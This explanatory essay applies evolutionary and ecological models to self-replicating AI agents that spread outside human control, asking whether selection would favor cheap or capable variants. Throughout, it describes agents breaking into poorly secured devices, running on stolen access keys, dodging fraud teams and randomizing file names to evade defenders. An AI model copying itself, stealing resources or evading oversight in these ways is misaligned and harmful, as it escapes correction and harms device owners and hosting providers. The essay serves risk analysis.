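# Would selection among self-replicating AI agents favor simpler or smarter variants?

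## What "simpler" and "smarter" mean for an AI that copies itself

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI program that can set up a working copy of itself on another computer without a person's help. Agents have already done this in experiments, as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note in *Reply to Boudry*. If such copies spread outside human control, they would vary, and some would leave more copies than others. After enough rounds of copying, natural selection would produce a population consisting mostly of whichever kind copied best. The question is whether those would be minimal programs that need few resources and multiply quickly, or capable ones that take more resources to copy and run but are better at finding money, hardware and places to hide.

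A simpler agent might run on a small language model, a few gigabytes in size, that fits on an ordinary laptop. It spreads by breaking into badly secured devices, using a few methods that fail on most machines. Each attempt takes almost no resources, so it keeps trying. A smarter agent might run on a model as strong as the best commercial ones, which needs a server full of expensive chips. To rent that server, it has to earn or steal money every hour and avoid being caught by the hosting company's fraud team. It copies itself rarely, but its copies usually survive. Which of the two has more descendants after a year depends on things like how quickly people clean their infected devices and how much an agent can earn per hour of rented hardware.

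### The parts of an AI agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, piece by piece. Training stores what the model learns in its weights, a long list of numbers adjusted until the predictions are good. The weights are an ordinary file. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. Anyone who has the file and hardware with enough memory can run the model. Some developers let anyone download their weights, and these models are called open-weight models. The companies with the strongest models, called frontier models, mostly keep the weights on their own servers and charge for each request.

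On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a model plus software, called the scaffold, that runs the commands the model writes, opens the web pages it names, and feeds the results back in for the next step. The scaffold also holds the agent's standing instructions, or prompt, and any notes the agent keeps between sessions. So an agent's behavior comes partly from the model's weights and partly from text files, and the agent can copy either.

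### What selection needs

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection, which Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, treats as the standard summary: members of a population vary in their traits (variation), offspring tend to resemble their parents in those traits (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential copying). None of these conditions requires cells or genes. Richard Dawkins's term for the thing that multiplies, the replicator, is just as broad: "anything in the universe of which copies are made", in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. If the copies must also pass on their differences, the term still covers RNA molecules, computer programs and AI agents.

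AI agents could come to differ from one another if an agent or a person edits a line of the agent's prompt, or if someone fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further on new examples so that its weights shift. Someone could also compress the weights, say from sixteen bits each to four, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size but usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. The scaffold could also start calling a different model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, also count merged models and newly written tools. According to Godfrey-Smith, selection can act on directed variation, so it could act on these changes even though most are deliberate, unlike mutations in DNA. But selection may explain less of the outcome when the variation is directed.

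Heredity covers whatever the new copy receives. Rana and Singh list prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-on sets of weights). Memories make AI agents unusual replicators by biological standards, because an agent that works out a trick and writes it into its notes passes the trick to every copy it makes afterward. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) classes this inheritance of learned improvements as Lamarckian evolution, after Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire in life. The copying doesn't have to be exact. Godfrey-Smith requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population, so an agent that paraphrases its own instructions each time could still meet the requirement.

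As for differential copying, speed alone can produce it. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, type A after one day and type B after two. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, so by a head count the types are equally fit. Per day they are far apart. A type's daily growth factor λ is the solution of

1 = Σ λ⁻ˣ l(x) m(x)

where l(x) is the chance of surviving to age x, m(x) is the number of offspring at that age, and the sum runs over all ages. For A this reduces to 1 = 2/λ, so λ = 2. For B it reduces to 1 = 2/λ², so λ = √2, or about 1.41. Start with one of each, and ten days later there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs.

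The simplest argument for replicators that need few resources is that the advantage of copying faster compounds. But survival also affects growth. If defenders delete three in ten As before they split, A's growth factor drops to 1.4, and the slow type grows very slightly faster. Fitness is therefore best understood as the rate at which a variant multiplies after losses.

Fast replication also doesn't help if the copies do not work. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) evolved tiny language models that each wrote the program for building and training its offspring. One run selected parents in proportion to replication speed alone. A mutant that had wrecked its own genes, and so skipped nearly all of the training, took 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in generation 18.

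### Copying the weights or copying the text files

A weight-based replicator copies its model's weights to new hardware and runs them there. It can keep operating without any company's permission, but it has to move a large file and find a machine that can run the model. A text-file replicator copies only the files that define its instructions and memory, and the new copy calls a model that somebody else runs. Forum writers call these "personality self-replicators". For an agent built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold, these files total about 50 kilobytes, a twenty-millionth of the terabyte above. Anyone can download the scaffold.

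Text files are also much easier to vary. A model can usually follow a clumsily edited instruction, while random changes to weights or code tend to break them. An agent that copies only its weight file produces an exact duplicate, so Hintze concludes that such a lineage cannot evolve. That is right for a single lineage with nothing else to inherit, but a population might start from several. People have published thousands of fine-tuned and compressed versions of open-weight models, and selection could favor some of these over others even if every copy were perfect, just as it does with Godfrey-Smith's fast and slow splitters, which also breed true. This selection would end once the best version had taken over. A weight-based agent also carries a prompt and notes, which can keep changing while the weights stay fixed.

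Hintze describes other ways for a model to reproduce, and the resources they require vary enormously. An agent could copy its weights and fine-tune the copy, which would require one training run per generation, but Hintze did not test this. Or a blank model could learn from its parent's output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models. After about two days on a rented data-center chip, the child's margin over chance on a set of benchmarks was roughly a third of its parent's. Producing a capable offspring this way isn't feasible for now, so a capable replicator would have to copy files.

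### Four things "simple" can mean

Someone who predicts that evolution will favor "simple" AI might mean agents that have little to copy, use little computing power per hour, can do only one kind of task, or have too little capability to do anything difficult. These properties often occur together in organisms and are easy to confuse, but an AI agent can have some without the others.

| Replicator | What it copies | Running cost | Range of tasks | Difficulty it can manage |
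|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-file agent calling a frontier model | tens of kilobytes | high | broad | high |
| Agent carrying a small open-weight model | a few gigabytes | low | broad | low |
| Agent carrying frontier-level weights | about a terabyte | high | broad | high |
| Hintze's block-catcher | about 3.5 kilobytes | very low | one game | perfect at that game |

The text-file replicator can be both small and smart, because it has almost nothing to copy but can call a frontier model at each step. Changing the model name in its settings turns a cheap, less capable agent into an expensive, more capable one without changing the size of its files. Copies inherit the change, which can go in either direction. Shorter programs do copy faster, but that gives no reason to expect one setting to beat the other. The outcome depends on whether the better model leads to enough extra copies to justify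 its higher running cost, and on who pays that cost. For example, an agent running on a stolen access key has a high running cost, but someone else pays it.

File size is also a poor guide to how hard an agent is to copy. A text-file agent's copy can't do anything until it has a server account and a way to pay for the model. The genome of Hintze's block-catcher is shorter than a page or two of text, but each copy has to train a new network from that genome.

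The block-catcher also shows that a narrow agent need not be weak. It is a lineage of self-replicating models whose genome includes a controller for a simple game, catching small falling blocks and dodging large ones. The controller started at chance level and played perfectly after 107 rounds of selection, but it can do nothing else. Hintze thinks a similar replicator that exploits a security weakness instead of catching blocks is within reach. Such an agent would count as simple by every measure in the table except how well it does its one task.

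A replicator that becomes too simple can no longer sustain its numbers. The minimum capability it needs, the capability floor, depends on the environment and on how much of the work other software does. Hintze gave 34 models a description of the digital environment and asked each to write a program that could replicate in it. Five of the nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of the seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. All eighteen models that Hintze ran locally in compressed form failed, the largest of which had 30 billion parameters. These results probably overstate the capability needed to spread, because inventing a replicator is harder than operating one somebody else has written, and copying a folder to a new server is easier than either.

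### Who decides what gets copied

*Evolvable AI* (2026), by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. Dogs, cattle and wheat came from the breeder scenario, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that AI evolution will start there too, because humans will at first decide which systems receive computing power. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks Müller and colleagues overstate how near the ecosystem scenario is.

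AI developers, acting as breeders, currently select strongly for "smarter" models. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the article, includes a figure contrasting livestock with AI. Farmers selected for traits that didn't affect their control over the animals' breeding, whereas AI developers select for benchmark scores, and greater cognitive ability may itself weaken their control. Customers also like low prices, so developers produce small, cheap models too, but only ones that are still good enough to sell.

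In an ecosystem, capability spreads if it leads to more copies on balance and otherwise disappears, because nobody rewards it for its own sake. A replicator also doesn't need much capability to cause trouble. The HUN-REN Centre gives the example of the rabies virus, which is very simple but manipulates the mammals it infects.

The two scenarios can overlap. Godfrey-Smith regards the line between natural and artificial selection as unimportant to biological theory, since the mechanism is the same either way. A text-file replicator could spread without anyone's approval and still depend on a company that can cut off its access to the model. That company would act somewhat like a breeder, removing the agents it notices and leaving the rest. The HUN-REN Centre argues that this is dangerous because imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever helps a variant escape that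 control. Whether a variant would need to be clever to escape, or just inconspicuous, would depend on how the company looks for such agents.

### Many cheap copies or fewer, better ones

Ecologists once had a neat pair of terms for this choice. They come from the logistic equation for population growth,

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

where N is the size of the population, r its growth rate per head when it is small, and K the number that the environment can support. Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002), in *r- and K-Selection Revisited*, trace the idea to Robert MacArthur and Edward Wilson, who in 1967 imagined the colonization of an island. The first arrivals find plenty of everything, so selection favors those that turn resources into offspring fastest. This is r-selection. When the island is full, selection favors those that use scarce resources efficiently and hold their own against competitors,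 which is K-selection. In 1970 Eric Pianka attached a set of traits to each: small bodies, early breeding and short lives for r, larger bodies, slow development and long lives for K.

Easily copied AI agents may first fill unguarded machines, then be displaced by fewer and better competitors once those machines are taken, but the old theory is weak support for this prediction. According to *Life-history theory in psychology and evolutionary biology* (Nettle and Frankenhuis, 2020), Pianka's traits were illustrative suggestions for an undergraduate class, not results of a formal model, and biologists have largely abandoned the scheme.

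Part of it did hold up. Reznick and colleagues describe experiments in which Laurence Mueller's group raised fruit flies for generations at either low or high density. The uncrowded lines evolved faster population growth at low density and slower growth at high density. The crowded lines evolved more competitive larvae, which fed faster. So crowding does change what selection favors, as MacArthur and Wilson had said, but it did not produce Pianka's package of life-history traits.

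Biologists later turned to models based on mortality at different ages. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* points out that rapid development, early reproduction and small size can also evolve in stable, fully occupied populations if mortality is high and crowding reduces juvenile survival or adult fertility. If something similar holds for AI agents, heavy deletion by defenders could keep favoring agents that copy themselves quickly and use few resources, long after the free machines had run out.

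K-selection does not necessarily favor smarter variants either. MacArthur and Wilson predicted that it would favor efficiency on a crowded island, and Pianka's list of K-selected traits includes a lower resource threshold, the ability to get by on less. Among AI agents competing for scarce computing power, the variant that needs the least could easily be the one with the smaller model.

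## Mathematical models: when a cheap replicator outgrows a capable one

Whether a small agent outgrows a large one depends on what each earns, what it costs to run and to copy, and how often someone deletes it. A short growth formula combines these quantities:

r = (bR − c)/k − d

Here r is the growth rate per copy per day. When resources are plentiful, a copy earns b per day, in money or in the value of stolen computing time. R is the abundance of those resources, from 0 (none) to 1 (as much as any copy can use). The running cost is c, the copying cost is k, and the removal rate d is the share of copies lost each day. The formula assumes that agents spend all their profit on copying. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are hypothetical.

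Suppose a copy of a small variant earns $3 a day, costs $1 a day to run and needs $10 to make another copy. With R = 1, its $2 profit pays for a fifth of a new copy each day. If defenders remove 5% of copies a day, r is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. A copy of a large variant earns $30 a day, costs $20 a day to run and needs $100 to make another copy, so its $10 profit pays for a tenth of a new copy each day. It is harder to catch, so defenders remove only 2% of copies a day, and r is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. The large variant makes five times the profit but grows about half as fast, because each copy costs ten times as much to make. Starting from one copy of each, there would be about 8,100 small agents and 120 large ones after 60 days.

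Suppose defenders learn to recognize the small variant's few tricks, so that its removal rate rises to 0.15 a day while the large variant's rises only to 0.03. The small variant's growth rate drops to 0.05 and the large one's to 0.07, so the large one now grows faster. The order changes because the extra removal falls mostly on the small variant. If both removal rates had risen by ten percentage points, the small variant would have kept its full lead in growth rate. Multiplying both original removal rates by the same factor also reverses the order once the factor is a little over three, because the small variant starts with the higher removal rate. Above a factor of five, both variants die out.

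Counting copies can also mislead about which variant dominates. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) measures an AI population in fixed units of computing power, so one large deployed model counts as several individuals. If each copy of the large variant uses 20 times as much computing power as a copy of the small one, as its running cost suggests, the large variant would use more computing power in total for the first 43 days at the original removal rates, despite being outnumbered from the start. In the long run, the faster-growing variant leads by either measure.

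### Paying more for copies that work

In the formula, every copy works. When some fail, a replicator that needs more computation can win just by failing less often. This happened in one of Hintze's experiments. Each of 100 tiny language models could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training itself from its genome used up part of this, and every offspring took another trillion. The ancestor used 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring, but only two of them were exact copies, and most of the others did not work. Then a mutation made the network slightly wider. Training now took 18.5 trillion operations, which left enough for only 21 offspring, but 12 of them were exact. The mutation spread through the population, followed by another that raised accuracy further and reduced training to 14.5 trillion operations. After 16 generations, the share of exact copies had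 risen from 5.5% to 92%.

Once a replicator copies itself well, it has less to gain from accuracy and more to gain from using fewer resources. Hintze followed another lineage, choosing at each step the child with the better combination of accuracy and low resource use. The resources needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The lineage also lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the pieces before it. The network could still reproduce its genome, because a table of which character belongs in each position is enough for that. This is parsimony pressure, selection for smaller or less resource-intensive variants that arises because larger ones take more time or resources to copy. The lineage also had a side task, learning a list of words, but never improved at it.

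These are single runs with very small networks, but the second lineage is a fair example of what to expect when a replicator's surroundings supply everything it needs and it only has to copy itself. Those conditions don't hold for an agent that has to break into a computer before it can copy itself.

### When many weak agents work together

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model such break-ins directly. Each agent tries to set up new agents by hacking, and an attempt takes a time τ. It succeeds with probability q and then adds κ agents on average. Meanwhile a fraction μ of the existing agents is lost. The population N changes according to

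τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

so it grows only if q is greater than μ/κ. Capability raises q, but what matters is the product κq. A cheap agent that succeeds one time in ten and then installs ten copies grows exactly as fast as a capable one that succeeds half the time and finds enough hardware for two.

The result changes if agents pool their work, because the chance of success then rises with the size of the population. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents working together succeed 10% of the time but need a 20% success rate to replace their losses, so the population shrinks. The example assumes a modest benefit from teamwork, with which a population of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow. Ecologists call this pattern, in which small populations shrink and larger ones grow, a strong Allee effect.

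A larger population can make up for lower individual capability, but it has to be much larger. In the same formula, agents that succeed 10% of the time on their own need a population of about 29 to start growing, while agents that succeed 15% of the time need only six. Needing few resources doesn't get a variant over the threshold, because below it losses outpace new copies. Somebody would have to launch enough agents at once. Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory and do not claim that current agents are near such a threshold. The evidence that teamwork helps in this way comes from cyberattack, mathematics and programming tasks, not replication.

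### Who wins when resources run short

As agents multiply, they use up the unguarded machines and the easy ways to earn money, so R falls. A variant stops growing when its profit only just replaces the copies it loses. Setting r to zero gives bR − c = dk, and the break-even resource level is

R* = (c + dk)/b

Ecologists call this break-even level R* ("R-star"). If a single resource limits every variant, the one with the lowest R* wins, because it keeps growing at resource levels where the others shrink. With the original removal rates, R* is 0.50 for the small variant and 0.73 for the large one. The small variant multiplies until it has pushed R down to 0.50, and at that level the large one loses 7% of its copies a day. With the higher removal rates, R* is 0.83 for the small variant and 0.77 for the large one, so the large one wins.

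| Variant | Income b | Running cost c | Copying cost k | Removal rate d | Growth at R = 1 | R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Large | 30 | 20 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Small, more removal | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Large, more removal | 30 | 20 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| Large, cheaper to copy | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
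| Large, earns more but costs more to copy | 60 | 20 | 300 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

In the first four rows, the variant that grows faster when resources are plentiful also wins when they are scarce. This is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, which have both variants earning 30% of their copying cost per day. In the last two rows, one variant grows faster at first and the other wins later. Halving the large variant's copying cost lets it outgrow the original small variant at first, 0.18 to 0.15, but the small one still has the lower R* and takes over once resources become scarce. If the large variant instead earns $60 a day and costs $300 to copy, the small one spreads first, and the large one overtakes it after R falls below 0.63. People used to expect this second sequence from r- and K-selection, but here it depends on the particular costs, and the reverse is just as possible.

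Copying cost matters much less in a crowded environment than in an empty one. It is multiplied by the removal rate in R*, so if few copies disappear, R* is close to c/b, the share of a copy's full income spent on running it. That share is a third for the small variant and two thirds for the large one. To win in a crowded environment, a capable agent therefore has to earn a lot relative to what it spends. An agent that runs on a stolen access key does very well by this measure, whatever the size of its model, because someone else pays to run it.

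The rule has a good record with organisms, but how far to trust it for AI agents is uncertain. It comes from the ecologist David Tilman's theory of resource competition. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a meta-analysis in which about 75% of tests supported the theory's predictions. Of 25 studies on phytoplankton, which are drifting microscopic algae, 23 gave strong support. *Species pool distributions along functional trade-offs shape plant productivity–diversity relationships* gives the same kind of break-even level for plants, which is a species' death rate divided by how well it turns the resource into growth.

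### How both types can persist

The type with the lowest R* excludes all others only if they compete for a single resource. *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) gives the general principle that the number of consumer species coexisting at a steady state cannot exceed the number of resources. With two resources, two types can persist if each is limited mainly by a different one and, as *Ecology theory disentangles microbial dichotomies* (2023) adds, each uses more of the resource that limits its own growth.

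AI agents could easily meet this condition. Small agents would be limited by the supply of badly secured laptops, and large ones by the supply of rentable servers. Neither type could easily use the other's machines, so they would compete little, and both could persist without either one winning.

Two types can coexist on a single resource if its supply varies over time or from place to place. The proof of competitive exclusion assumes, among other things, that conditions stay constant, and *The competitive exclusion principle in stochastic environments* (2018) cites models from the 1970s in which several species live on one resource because the environment varies over time. Dividing the resource into patches also allows coexistence. In the simulations of *Dynamic Phenotypic Clustering in Noisy Ecosystems*, small groups colonize separate patches, grow until the food there is gone, and then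 disperse. When the overall population is high, most patches receive several species, and the fastest grower gets most of the food. But fast growers in this model waste food, so when they do well, the overall population falls. More patches then start with a single species, which lets slow, efficient types grow large populations without competition. The internet is patchy in much the same way, since an agent may enter one network alone and find another already full of other agents.

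A slower grower can also survive by switching foods sooner. Many bacteria pause when one food runs out and they have to switch to another. In *Diauxic lags explain unexpected coexistence in multi-resource environments*, one species grew faster and another had a shorter pause. In a model, this trade-off was enough for both to survive on two foods. Similarly, a versatile agent that recovered within hours when a hosting company closed its accounts might survive alongside one that copied itself faster but took days to recover.

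The growth formula treats the removal rate d as fixed for each variant, but defenders may concentrate on the most common variant, since it does the most damage and supplies the most samples to study. A variant that became common would then be removed faster, leaving room for rarer ones. But a variant that is hard to remove may still die out, because defenses use resources too. In a model of prey that divide their effort between feeding and defense, *Defense–competition trade-offs shape prey eco-evolutionary dynamics across environmental gradients* found that two types could coexist only if the trade-off was weak. Otherwise, the type that put the most effort into feeding always won.

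### Copying errors and the limit on length

Biology has another reason to expect simple replicators, at least early on. A longer genome takes more resources to copy, and it also offers more places for an error. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the consequence in 1971. Suppose each symbol of a sequence has a probability Q of being copied correctly, so that a sequence of L symbols has a probability Q^L of coming through intact. Suppose also that the best sequence multiplies s times as fast as its mutants. It stays in the population only if

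Q^L > 1/s, or approximately L < ln s/(1 − Q)

If the best sequence copies itself twice as fast as the rest but fewer than half its copies are intact, it loses more to mutation than it gains from copying faster. This limit is called the error threshold. With this twofold advantage, the longest sequence that selection can maintain is about 69 symbols at one error per hundred symbols, and about 693 at one error per thousand. *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) puts the limit at between 100 and 1,000 units for molecules that copied themselves without proofreading. According to *Tempo and mode in quasispecies evolution*, the same threshold limits the genome length of RNA viruses.

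*Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) describes a paradox Eigen saw in this. The first replicators had no enzymes to correct errors, so they had to be short. But a short sequence cannot encode such an enzyme, so replicators seemingly could never have grown longer.

An AI agent that copies files does not have this problem. Computers copy files almost perfectly, and a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents, reveals nearly any difference between a copy and the original. With 1 − Q close to zero, the limit on L practically disappears, and a terabyte of weights can be copied as safely as a page of text. The operating system also does the copying for any program, however small, so an agent doesn't need its own mechanism for copying accurately. The error threshold therefore gives no reason to expect weight-based replicators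 to be small.

The formula might still apply to agents that rewrite their own instructions from memory instead of copying the file. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts a text-file replicator at 50 KB, or roughly 50,000 characters. With s = 2, the formula would allow about one harmful error per 72,000 characters. Hintze's simplest replicator, which had to output its 1,791-byte genome from memory, made 43 exact copies in 60 attempts. That is about one error per 5,400 bytes, and nearly every error was fatal. At that rate, the longest sustainable text would be around 3,700 characters. A large model would retype a file much more accurately than Hintze's tiny network, and an agent has little reason to retype a file it could copy.

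Deliberate rewriting is more of a risk. When agents summarize their notes and revise their prompts, errors usually remove an instruction rather than a letter. Suppose an agent needs 40 instructions in its prompt to spread, and each rewrite drops or garbles 2% of them. Only about 45% of the rewritten prompts would have all 40. If an agent with the full set multiplies twice as fast as one without, 45% is slightly too few to sustain the full set, which would gradually vanish from the population. With a 1% loss, about 67% would be complete, and selection could maintain the full set.

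This calculation wrongly treats the rewrites as random damage. A model that understands a prompt's purpose can restore a missing instruction, and some rewrites are improvements. The formula also assumes that there is one good sequence and that all others are equally bad, but a good prompt can be worded in many ways. According to *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017), the trade-off between length and error rate need not hold without that assumption. The loss of whatever an agent doesn't need for spreading seems more likely than a collapse. One of Hintze's lineages carried a short story that nothing selected for, and over 300 steps it shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282 as its meaning drifted. Another carried 100 facts. After 300 steps, 26 of them had mutated, and the lineage could answer 84 of the 100 questions. An agent's instructions to behave well might erode in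 the same way if they didn't help it grow.

### Replicators that earn by predicting

The growth formula assumes that a capable agent earns more. *Information theory, predictability, and the emergence of complex life* (Seoane and Solé, 2017) presents a model that explains where the extra income comes from. Its replicators, called guessers, live on a string of random zeros and ones and try to predict it bit by bit. Every guess has a cost, and every correct guess earns a reward. The ratio of cost to reward, α, measures how harsh the environment is. A guesser survives if its share of correct guesses is higher than α. If α is below 0.5, any guesser survives, because chance alone produces enough correct guesses.

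A guesser's complexity is the number of bits, n, in the pattern it stores. It starts by guessing whichever bit is more common in the string. If that is right, it guesses the bit that most often comes next, and so on through the pattern, returning to the beginning after a mistake. This works because a short random string always has some accidental regularities. A string of 30 bits, for example, can contain at most 30 of the 1,024 possible ten-bit sequences, so after a few correct guesses only one continuation may be possible. In longer strings the regularities fade, starting with those a simple guesser can use. Whenever α is above 0.5, simple guessers therefore die out in some environments where complex ones survive.

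Surviving is easier than winning, however. When Seoane and Solé made guessers of sizes one to four compete for 100 places, each had to save up an amount proportional to its size before it could copy itself. Simple guessers took over the predictable environments and complex ones the less predictable environments, with a few mixtures in between that may not have been permanent. Since all the guessers made the same number of guesses on average, growth was roughly proportional to

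(share of correct guesses − α)/n

which has the same form as profit divided by copying cost. Suppose a simple guesser is right 70% of the time and one four times its size is right 80% of the time. At α = 0.60, the simple one grows twice as fast, 0.10 against 0.20/4 = 0.05. At α = 0.68 the complex one is ahead, 0.03 to 0.02, and above 0.70 the simple one can't survive at all.

In *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life*, Seoane and Solé (2019) repeated the competition with 1,000 places and guessers of up to ten bits. When correct guesses earned large rewards, simple, less accurate guessers won because they needed less reward before they could copy themselves. Complex guessers won when rewards were smaller, and the whole population collapsed when rewards became too small even for them.

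The finding that austerity favors complexity depends on the assumption that a complex guesser uses no more resources per guess than a simple one, though it needs more to copy itself. That assumption doesn't fit AI very well, because a large language model uses more resources than a small one for every word it produces. If each guess took a fifth more resources for the larger guesser in the example, then as conditions got harsher it would die out at α = 0.67, before the simple one did. Seoane and Solé mention that a model could deduct resources from guessers according to the size of their machinery, but they leave that for other work. Their model shows that selection can favor resource-intensive prediction. How often it would do so among AI agents depends on how quickly income rises with model size compared with running cost.

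Parasites shift the balance toward complexity. In the 2019 model, a parasite predicts either its host's stored pattern or the host's guesses, and takes part of the host's reward each time it is right. Simple hosts are easier to predict, so they lose more. Adding even the simplest parasite, which stores a single bit, considerably raised the hosts' average complexity. It also made the population collapse in milder conditions than it did without parasites, because hosts that had barely broken even no longer could.

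In Seoane and Solé's simulations, hosts and parasites that could both evolve often drove each other toward greater complexity, with no sign of slowing before the simulations ended. Biologists call this Red Queen dynamics. In some runs, complexity stalled for long periods or temporarily fell much lower. Parasites have also evolved in Tierra and Stringmol, two computer worlds of self-copying programs.

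Defenders who recognize an agent by its habits would put it under similar pressure, even though they delete it instead of living off it. But an agent can become hard to predict without becoming smarter. In another of the 2019 experiments, hosts could flip some of their own guesses at random. They guessed correctly less often, but parasites of middling strength starved, so the hosts did better overall. Random flips didn't help against parasites that took too little to survive anyway, or so much that they survived regardless. A simple agent might likewise evade defenders by randomizing its timing and file names, which requires hardly any capability.

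### Rising complexity without selection for it

After AI agents had copied themselves for a year, the most capable one could be far more capable than any at the start even if selection had not favored smarter variants. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould made a similar argument about complexity in the history of life. Life began near a "left wall", the minimum complexity a living thing can have, so lineages that changed at random could only spread toward greater complexity. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* quotes Gould's description of the rise in maximum complexity as "a passive consequence of growth in a system with no directional bias".

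Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering along a sidewalk with a wall on one side. In a simple calculation, 1,000 lineages start at the wall, and at each step every lineage moves up or down in complexity with equal probability, except that it can't pass through the wall. Although nothing favors complexity, after 100 steps the average lineage is about eight steps above the wall and the highest is a little over thirty. Most are still fairly close to where they began.

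The biologist Daniel McShea called this kind of trend passive. He called a trend driven if most lineages move in the same direction. Several tests can help distinguish the two. In a driven trend, the minimum complexity usually rises along with the maximum, whereas in a passive one the simplest forms stay as simple as they were, as bacteria have. Another test compares ancestors with their descendants. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* applied McShea's tests to these photosynthetic bacteria and concluded that the trend was driven. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* examined the backbones of mammals and their extinct relatives, and rejected both a random walk and a steady long-term push. The evidence better fitted lineages moving from one stable level of complexity to another. Gould's explanation is therefore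 possible for any given group, but it can't be assumed.

Complexity can also trend up or down without selection if the changes themselves are biased in one direction. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space* (Dera, Nardin and colleagues, 2026) reviews models in which random mutations tend to make complex forms simpler, because there are more ways to break an intricate structure than to extend it. The maximum complexity can still rise, but the most complex forms become rarer. Random changes to an AI model's weights probably have a similar bias, while an agent that designs its own successors could have a bias toward complexity.

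Gould's argument also depends on where the lineages start. An agent that runs on one of the smallest models able to sustain it would start near the capability floor, as life did, and drift could only make its descendants more capable. If an agent instead started on the strongest weights anyone can obtain, its descendants could easily switch to weaker models but not to stronger ones, so average capability would fall even without selection on capability. In either case, investigators would learn more by comparing copies with their parents and counting how many of each kind survived. A seized server could easily hold both parent and copy, whereas paleontologists rarely find a parent and its offspring together.

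## Models in which agents redesign their own copies

Mutation in DNA is blind, but an AI agent can decide how its copies will differ from it. If a hosting company keeps closing its accounts, the agent might work out why and give its next copy a better way to sign up. This could weaken the pressure toward simplicity, because useful changes would be more common and because an agent could keep a resource-intensive ability that it expects to need later. But an agent can also decide to make its copies smaller. Two mathematical papers from 2026 model evolution by design. Neither has a variable for an agent's size or the resources needed to copy it, so their theorems about fitness and speed don't show whether agents would redesign themselves to be simpler or smarter.

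### Evolution on a tree of designs

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris starts from a standard model of mutation and selection. In that model one mutation can undo another, so a population wanders among a fixed set of genotypes and settles into a stable mixture. Harris replaces this with an infinite tree of programs, in which each program designs successors and no program ever reappears. Qₙₘ is the probability that program m designs program n, given that it produces a successor at all. The fitness fₘ is the amount of computing power that humans give to m's successors. The amount of program n in the next generation is

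yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

This is a breeder scenario. Humans can't choose what a program proposes, but they can choose whether to run it.

Fitness doesn't have to rise in this model. Suppose half the programs have a fitness of 2 and half a fitness of 1, for a mean of 1.5. Two thirds of the next generation descend from the fitter half, so selection alone would raise the mean to 1.67. But if every successor is 0.3 less fit than its parent, the mean falls to 1.37. The model doesn't require programs to be good enough designers to make successors fitter than themselves. Harris's simplest counterexample is a tree without branches, in which each program has only one possible successor. There are then no variants to select among, and fitness can fall to zero.

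Over many generations, selection favors programs with the highest lineage exponent, the average factor (a geometric mean) by which a program's descendants multiply per generation. It can therefore favor abilities that help only later. Suppose an ability reduces an agent's offspring by 2% in every generation but protects it from a security update that deletes 90% of the agents without it. If updates come every 50 generations, the reduction lowers the carriers' numbers by 64% between updates, which is less than the 90% that the others lose, so the carriers spread. If updates come every 150 generations, the reduction reaches 95% and the ability disappears. The break-even interval is about 114 generations. An agent with foresight could give its copies the ability before the first update, but the ability would reduce their offspring between updates just as much as if it had arisen by mutation.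 An agent could lessen that reduction by keeping the ability in a file and loading it only when needed.

Harris proves that fitness rises under a condition called η-locking, which requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η of designing a locked copy. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and only ever makes exact copies of itself. If there is also an upper limit to the fitness programs can reach, mean fitness converges to that limit. Locked copies preserve each improvement, so a good design survives even if all its other successors are worse.

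In the long run, locked programs, which no longer redesign anything, make up almost the entire population, although a few others may keep supplying new designs for locked copies to spread. This suggests a route to simplicity that Harris does not model. A program that only copies itself does not need the ability to design successors. If that ability requires a large model, a smaller copy without it would be fitter, unless the agent also needs the large model to earn money or avoid deletion.

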